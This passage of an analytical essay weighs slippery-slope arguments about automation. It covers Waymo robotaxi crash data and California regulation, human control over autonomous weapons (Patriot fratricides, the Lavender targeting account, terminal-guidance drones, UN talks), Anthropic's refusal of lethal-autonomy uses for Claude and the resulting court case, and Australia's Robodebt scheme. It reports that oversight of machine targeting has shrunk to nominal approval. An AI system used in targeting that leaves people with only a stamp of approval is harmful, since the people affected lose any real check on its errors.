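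Automation has gone further in taxis than in private cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and had a fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It provided 1,528,823 rides in California that September, about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

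People still choose a self-driving car's destination and operating domain, and the car decides when to brake, change lanes or pull out. If it meets something it can't interpret, it can contact a person at a remote centre, who gives it information about the scene.

Countries differ on who must approve driverless vehicles. Germany has allowed them in approved operating areas since 2021, if a person can monitor and deactivate them remotely. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the states decide whether cars may drive without anyone at the wheel.

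California requires autonomous vehicle companies to get permission in stages. They test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer the service to the public. Rules that the state approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles, as Fredly (2026) explains in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must also approve any expansion of where and under what conditions their vehicles can operate. The California Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated safety plan from Waymo in August 2026 that covered a larger area and a new vehicle model.

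### How safe the taxis are

Two sets of figures compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, one from Waymo and the other from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | IIHS | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Where | Four cities, without freeways | Five metropolitan areas, without freeways |
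| Comparison group | All human drivers in the same places and years | All human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where the taxis drive most |
| All crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% fewer | Not among its main results |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | Not given | 95% fewer |

Companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers leave about half of theirs unreported. To make the two comparable, the IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. If anything, the method favours human drivers, because it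 counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the taxis had driven few miles, it was 4% higher.

"All human drivers" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A driverless taxi could crash less often than the average for this group and still crash more often than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so it can't work out their crash rate. It does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than cars built between 2018 and 2021. This makes it unlikely that newer vehicles explain the difference, although Waymo helped with the study.

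Empty taxis complicate the comparison too, since nobody inside them can get hurt. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Without the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The occupied cars had only 80 crashes, and Jang compares the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated is also 82% below the human rate, and the company says this measure does not depend on whether anyone is in the taxi.

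Nobody yet knows whether Waymo's driverless taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. The United States has a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be normal over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. The actual number could easily be one or five by chance alone. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to tell.

The argument from consistency assumes that driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. There is therefore good evidence for this assumption for Waymo's cars on city streets, but much less for its competitors' cars. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage.

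### Back off the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and neither comparison covers those trips. It suspended them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the fault. It then resumed freeway trips, but in November three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows it has solved the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

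Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too, although California's order did not require it to. It said it would keep testing on freeways with a person behind the wheel. No one had been hurt in the construction zones, and the company had more than 200 million driverless miles of experience. Its return to human supervision on freeways is a clear counterexample to the idea that delegation only ever increases.

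It also shows how practice can move faster than the rules, since the cars were back on the freeway before anyone had established that the June repair worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Similarly, it is unclear whether that repair worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has since opened an inquiry into the new software because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, one while a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

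These failures do not contradict the good crash figures, because mistakes such as driving into a closed lane barely affect an average over millions of miles if they are rare or if luck prevents a crash. Regulators need to look at individual failures as well as averages, and the DMV acted on the failures.

### What let the machines advance, and what stopped them

Transport automation has worked best in narrow operating domains. Engineers can fence off a metro line or equip a runway for automatic landing, and Waymo added one city at a time. But it is easier to limit where a car drives than what it meets there. A power cut in San Francisco, where Waymo had a permit, left its taxis stranded. In Texas and Georgia, its cars drove into flooded streets, and the company had to suspend service. Recalls in November concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where a police officer was directing traffic,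 according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Regulators also need a way to measure errors before they approve the step, but sometimes the evidence can't be gathered without approval. Airlines, for example, can't collect data on flying passengers with one pilot in cruise until they are allowed to do it. California gets around this problem by using safety drivers, so a company can collect data on the machine's mistakes while a person is there to correct them. There is no equally simple test for the single pilot, because a second pilot in the cockpit would make the flight safe but prevent researchers from studying how someone copes alone.

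Fisher and colleagues use "certification" to mean an independent body's check on whether a system complies with regulations. Certification can only be as good as those regulations, and in 2020 Fisher's team found that most existing standards covered autonomy and uncertainty barely or not at all. California's rules leave a similar gap. They require the DMV to be satisfied that a driverless car poses no "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term, as Inside Global Tech notes. Federal checks can come after a vehicle is already in service. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, one day after it started service in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

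Weak standards matter less if the regulator can withdraw its permission. In 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise never restarted its taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it a year later. Withdrawing permission may become harder as a service grows, because more passengers and employees will depend on it. The freeway ban did not apply to Waymo's much larger business on ordinary streets, so it did not test whether California would shut that business down.

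California used to prohibit driverless heavy trucks. Its rules of April 2026 allow them after 500,000 miles of testing at each stage, ten times the requirement for light vehicles. Anyone who warned in 2020 that driverless taxis would lead to driverless trucks can claim to have been right about the order of events. That order doesn't show that the taxis led to the trucks, because freight companies had their own reasons to want trucks without drivers. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, are suing to have the rules repealed. They cite the mistakes of Waymo's taxis as a reason to keep people in vehicles up to 16 times as heavy.

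## Human control over the use of force

Delegation in transport has usually stopped when someone who could grant or withdraw permission was not satisfied with the evidence. Armies approve their own weapons, so governments and campaigners have instead sought to limit delegation with a rule that people must keep control over the use of force. Almost every government accepts some version of this rule. Whether it can stop delegation from spreading from weapons that shoot at missiles to weapons that hunt people depends on what counts as control, and on whether armies keep to one definition as their weapons change.

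### Three standards

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase is appealing partly because it is hard to oppose. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it much more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions that they apply to both weapons and driverless cars.

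The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a commander who launches Harpy, a missile that homes in on radars, wants to destroy the enemy's air defences but also wants to spare a radar that stands on a school. Harpy responds to the reason for attacking but can't respond to the reason for holding back, because it detects radar signals and not schools. This would hardly matter in an empty desert. Control therefore depends on where people use a weapon as well as on how it works, much as a driverless car's safety depends on its operating domain.

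Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and accept that others may justly hold them responsible. A soldier who presses the fire button without knowing that the software sometimes mistakes lorries for rocket launchers doesn't meet this condition, though someone else involved in designing or using the system might.

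Neither condition requires a person to press a button for each shot. A commander who launched a missile an hour ago may have control, and a soldier who approves every shot may lack it. This definition fits many real cases, but it may disappoint campaigners because it offers fewer objections to autonomous weapons as they improve. A weapon that could recognise schools and people trying to surrender, for example, would satisfy tracking better than Harpy does. The definition also leaves open whose reasons the weapon should track if a general and a military lawyer disagree.

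US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It does not require a person to approve each target. American diplomats have told other governments that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons, including human-supervised ones that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for its crew to handle, so a gun like Phalanx would not need review.

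The word "appropriate" sets no minimum for human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A government can therefore easily claim to have complied, and others would struggle to disprove it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes practical limits on autonomous weapons, most of which an inspector could check without a theory of responsibility. Since 2021 it has said that states should restrict what these weapons may attack, for how long, over how large an area and on what scale. It also says states should use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and under the supervision of a person who can intervene in time. The committee wants unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people banned outright.

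### Limits set beforehand and a live veto

The Red Cross list combines two ways of controlling a weapon. A commander can set limits before launch, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, or somebody can watch the attack and call it off. Limits set beforehand work even if the enemy jams the radio, but they can't account for anything the commander didn't foresee. Someone supervising the attack can respond to unforeseen events if they have enough time and can see what is happening.

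A commander can foresee much less when a drone searches a larger area for longer. Suppose that one drone searches a single square kilometre for ten minutes, while another searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours. If unexpected people and vehicles turn up at the same rate everywhere, the second drone has 6,000 times as many chances to meet one, because it searches 100 times the area for 60 times as long. A commander who has just looked at the single square kilometre knows most of what the first drone will find, but nobody could know that much about the larger area, although both drones may run the same software and have the same list of permitted targets.

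A definition of autonomous weapons based only on what the machine does can mislead. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. That uncertainty depends partly on the limits on the weapon's use, which a commander can tighten without changing the weapon.

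### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that meaningful human control is ill-defined and possibly a red herring. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she compares two mistaken attacks that were under human control. In 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers missed the mistake. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors in that attack.

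The embassy was a fixed target, and planners usually spend days or weeks on such an attack before a senior official, advised by lawyers, approves it. The pilot who releases the bomb is busy flying and watching for missiles, and has little capacity to reconsider. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control comes at the moment of approval. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do the pilot's part from over 1,000 miles away, and in her view much more accurately. The helicopters, by contrast, were moving and unidentified, so the pilots had to decide quickly what they were looking at. In 2019 Cummings thought computer vision was far too unreliable to make that judgment.

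Cummings would therefore have people certify an attack at two layers. At the strategic layer, a person with authority would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. At the design layer, arms makers and armed forces would prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify the target and follow the rules of engagement better than people would. The testing would have to meet international standards, which nobody has written yet. If a weapon ever passed that test for moving targets, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it. She would also end American arms makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

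The proposal depends on a test that doesn't exist. Cummings acknowledges that engineers can't predict when a vision system will misidentify something, giving the example of a network that recognises a school bus on its wheels but not one lying on its side. In war, vehicles are often in odd positions, and the enemy will add decoys. There is also no obvious candidate to do the testing. Certification in Fisher and colleagues' sense needs an independent body, and a major power seems unlikely to let foreigners test its newest weapons. In the United States, the Senate draft that the Arms Control Association describes would give the job to the Pentagon's own testing office, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

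A philosopher such as Asaro would object that even a perfect score does not give a machine the authority to kill. But Cummings's strategic layer is a form of human control set beforehand, so the two disagree only about cases where no person has chosen the particular target. An official approves the building that a Tomahawk strikes, but nobody approves each lorry that a lorry-hunting drone attacks. Certification can only measure how often the drone is right about lorries in general, while the safety of the people in the next lorry depends on whether it is right about that one.

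### What air defence has done to the standard

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its crew can approve each launch or switch to an automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it twice killed allied airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them, had very little time to decide, and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

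Ten days later, a Patriot battery falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, but its approval didn't help because it had little information besides the machine's mistaken output. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, Patriot failed to track the crew's most obvious reason for not firing, that the aircraft was British. It also did poorly on their tracing condition. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That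 approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Bode and Watts examined these accidents and the wider history of air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which draws on a catalogue of 28 such systems from around the world. They found that as manufacturers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators now do less, but the work left to them is very hard. They have to judge within seconds whether a complicated machine is mistaken, often without knowing how it reached its result or having another source of information. Armed forces nevertheless treat this as adequate human control. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have lowered the standard for human control,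 without any government announcing a change or any conference debating one.

This is the best evidence for a slippery slope inside the military, and much better than any evidence connecting weapons with cars. The earlier and later steps belong to the same institutions. Officers who have worked for years with a nominal veto could plausibly come to see it as the normal amount of control, through the same process by which Volokh thinks laws change attitudes. Anyone can also use the precedent, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* does.

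However, faster missiles would have reduced the operators' role even if nobody had changed their idea of control, so it is hard to separate the effect of precedent from the effect of speed. The lower standard has also stayed largely within air defence for about forty years. Many governments that tolerate it there want to prohibit weapons that target people, which suggests that the precedent has not determined their position on other weapons. Not everyone in the military accepted the lower standard, either. In response to the deaths in Iraq, the Defense Science Board's task force recommended more involvement and control by Patriot's operators, with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible.

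### Approving a list of people

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham anonymously that a computer system called Lavender helped the army choose people to kill in Gaza. Abraham published their account in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and in the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

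The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it has no AI system that identifies militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check which version is right. Israel's large-scale use of AI for targeting is less disputed. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

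If the officers are right, the approval did little to prevent mistakes. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate from the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch the women whom the system had marked by mistake, but hardly any of the wrongly marked men.

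Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike and people carried it out. A treaty that covered only weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention would therefore not apply to it. By the standard of tracking, though, its users may have had less control than the crew of a ship's gun, whose targets are nearly always missiles. The case matters for the slippery slope because an army could keep its promise that a human decides every strike while the human's part in the decision shrinks to almost nothing. A rule meant to prevent that would have to cover the time and information the person has, for instance by requiring evidence from a source other than the machine.

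The officers' account also shows that people can use their control to make matters worse. They said that the army, not software, had decided beforehand how many civilians it would accept killing along with each low-ranking militant, at times 15 or 20.

### The last 500 metres

Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine can finish an attack by themselves. Mother Jones reports that software takes control for the last 500 metres. The pilot picks a target on the video link, and the drone tracks it and steers into it, even if jamming cuts the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

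For those 18 seconds, nobody can call off the attack. If a family walks up to the vehicle, the drone will not respond. The same is true of an artillery shell, which can be in the air for longer. The gunner may never have seen the target, whereas the drone's pilot saw it moments before the link failed. The control set beforehand is very tight because it limits the drone to one object that a person has just chosen. Most people who accept artillery should therefore accept this drone.

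It is harder to say why the software should take over at 500 metres. Better jamming gives each side a reason to let it take over at two kilometres, and then at ten. Over that distance the target may drive behind a building, and a drone that has to find it again is close to choosing a target for itself. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had reportedly chosen its own target. A limit on how long a drone may fly without contact would be arbitrary, but so is the voting age, and engineers could build the limit into the software. However, an army with a shorter limit than its enemy's would lose more drones to jamming.

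### Nuclear launch

The most widely accepted stopping point concerns the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

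The idea of keeping people in decisions to use force is older than these pledges. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. It monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, but left the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. They kept people in the decision despite extreme military pressure.

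Human control over nuclear launch has lasted partly because saving a few seconds brings little advantage to a country whose submarines can retaliate days later, while a false alarm could be fatal to both sides. The trade-off is quite different for a drone pilot, so success with nuclear launch is weak evidence about smaller weapons.

The limit is also narrow. The draft law that the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. A president who has a few minutes to decide, and who gets both the warning and the list of targets from software, could be in much the same position as the officer with 20 seconds for each name.

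### A company that refused

In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to set its own stopping point for military uses of its AI model, Claude. It had allowed the US military to use Claude to develop weapons, analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that the company's contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. The company refused on 26 February.

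Anthropic objected to the weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In a public statement that day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day become critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. Better technology could remove this objection, which puts him closer to Cummings than to Asaro.

In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain. His officials ordered its removal within 180 days, and contractors could no longer use it in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated the company's right to free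 speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product to disrupt its function, and Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. The majority answered that a company that deliberately trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever the motive. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the judges added that they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

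Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

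These lawsuits concern procurement law and free speech, so neither will settle whether a machine may choose whom to kill. But they show that a stopping point is weak if it depends on one supplier, because the department could punish Anthropic and buy from its competitors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal. Still, Anthropic had already sold a great deal to the military and had strong commercial reasons to take the next step. It kept both prohibitions at considerable cost, which is not what a slippery-slope argument would lead one to expect.

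### American policy

The department maintains that nothing has changed. An official told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic was about keeping the option to let AI do so in the future.

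The department's doctrine suggests that it may want to use that option. In April 2026 it revised its manual on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not publish the new version. Under the old practice, a person initiates each action. The new chapter on the future foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A presidential memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

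Critics can fairly describe this as the next step on the slope that Bode and Watts found in air defence, but it is still a forecast in a manual, and Congress may hinder it. The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Operators would need the ability and the data to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft would also start a register of failures and near misses, as aviation has long had. The committee still urged the department to "maximize" its use of the technology. In mid-November Congress had not yet passed the defence bill that contains these rules, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain because the Democrats are about to take over both chambers.

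### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. In early September 2026, a group of experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report by Glavcom, relays what three people who knew about the closed meetings told The Washington Post about changes to the text on the last day. They said that over about 15 hours, the American and Russian delegations succeeded in removing requirements that AI systems work "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, twice as many as others had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments.

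The review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, and about 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so governments have a mandate to develop an instrument instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They have until 2028, and the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

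Accounts of countries' positions are not entirely consistent. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, while the United States sought a compromise. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. China and Iran were also open to a protocol.

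The states that opposed a binding mandate have a serious case. The law of war already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions with any weapon, and some delegations argued that this is enough. A definition written now might also prohibit too much. Cummings warns that a ban could cover missiles that already hit fixed targets more accurately than pilots do, and could rule out future weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A binding treaty would restrain the countries that obey it, but verifying that a rival had not changed its software would be very hard. Voluntary rules are quicker to agree on and easier to revise. More than 50 countries have endorsed the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

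The argument that existing law is enough would be stronger if that law specified how much a commander must know before an attack. It requires a judgement about the harm to civilians but doesn't limit how large an area or how long a search one judgement may cover. The Red Cross wants to add such limits. The worry about definitions is a reason to draft carefully. A treaty limited to weapons that target people would not affect Tomahawk and Phalanx in their usual roles. The difficulty of verification is the strongest of these objections, and no one has a good answer to it yet.

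The United States and Russia probably objected to more than legal force. In September the text had no legal force, and they still removed the human check on targets identified by AI. That check was about as modest a form of human control as anyone has proposed, and it would have applied to systems like Lavender.

Most governments want binding limits on autonomous weapons, so the world does not seem to have drifted into accepting them. A small number of military powers can block such limits in this convention. The majority could avoid that veto by negotiating elsewhere, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably stay out.

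## Machine decisions in government

An agency often needs only a budget and some software, and rarely a treaty, to have a computer decide who gets a benefit or who has to pay one back. Governments have used computers for such decisions for years, so the last step in the chain that supposedly starts with driverless cars has already partly happened.

### How a governance decision differs from driving

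Almost everyone agrees that a car should take people where they want to go without hurting anybody, but people disagree about what a benefit office should do. It can pay quickly and accept that some money will go to people who aren't entitled to it, or it can check every claim and make honest families wait for their rent money. Better software might reduce both kinds of error, but programmers can't run a test to find out how many wrongly accused parents are acceptable for each fraudster caught, which is a question political parties fight elections over.

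An official also owes reasons to the person affected, who needs them to contest the decision. And because the power is public, a claimant can't take the claim to another state the way someone who dislikes driverless taxis can take a bus, and the state can seize the claimant's tax refund. Chesterman therefore treats such decisions as a problem of legitimacy.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how judges, teachers and social workers must treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. These demands conflict even without computers. Software makes it easier to apply rules consistently but harder to take individual circumstances into account.

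### Decisions a computer should not make

The best-known objection to machines in such roles comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. He criticized John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, for claiming that judges know nothing that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in some cases, but he thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept, because it has never lived a human life.

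The usual reply is that we should compare the computer with real officials, who can be biased, slow and opaque. Green, a critic of these systems, cites evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. He also cites American studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An official who refuses a claim out of dislike can write down a respectable reason, and nobody can inspect the thinking behind the decision.

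This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that human officials decide well. It doesn't refute Weizenbaum, who objects to machines making these decisions even when they are right, but he would have to say how many more bad decisions people should accept to have a human make them. His principle also doesn't apply to a lot of administrative work, such as dividing a number by 26, because he wanted to keep computers away from tasks that demand wisdom.

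### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less they receive. The tax office has a separate record of what their employers paid them over the year. For years the Department of Human Services used a computer as a clerical aid to compare the two records. When they didn't match, an official could look into it, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Officials sometimes estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging the annual figure, but according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, they did so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information that made the estimate plausible.

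The department began piloting changes to the procedure in 2015. It stopped collecting the evidence itself and asked recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they didn't answer, or couldn't find their payslips, the system divided the year's income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If this implied an overpayment, the system raised a debt. The department took repayments out of current benefits and used debt collectors to pursue former recipients who didn't respond. An online platform then removed officials from most cases, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

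A made-up example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A casual worker has no shifts for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims the full benefit. In each of the other 13, she earns A$2,000 and claims nothing. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

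| Per fortnight | What happened | What averaging assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight could have the same annual total as someone whose earnings varied, so no calculation based on that total can tell them apart. Averaging gives sensible answers only for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits don't have. Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

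The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Under the settlement described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government agreed to declarations that such debts were not validly made where it had no other evidence of steady earnings. It also agreed not to recover the debts it had raised this way against 433,000 people. Some people had borrowed or drawn on their pensions to pay, and some had taken their own lives. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. The catchwords at the head of its judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), include "fiasco in public administration". The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement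 approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion.

Robodebt caused harm because its rule was unlawful and because recipients had to disprove debts that the department should have had to prove. Automation multiplied that harm by letting the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people without an official checking whether each person owed the money. Autonomy played no part in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the system was "extremely rigid" and would carry on until people changed its rules, and anyone could have worked out the false debts by hand in advance.

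Robodebt provides some evidence for a slippery slope within a single agency. The data matching already existed, so turning its results into debts was cheap, and the government expected to collect more than A$1 billion. The same process occurs in Volokh's example of the street cameras. But driverless vehicles had no influence on Robodebt, and the government eventually reversed the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

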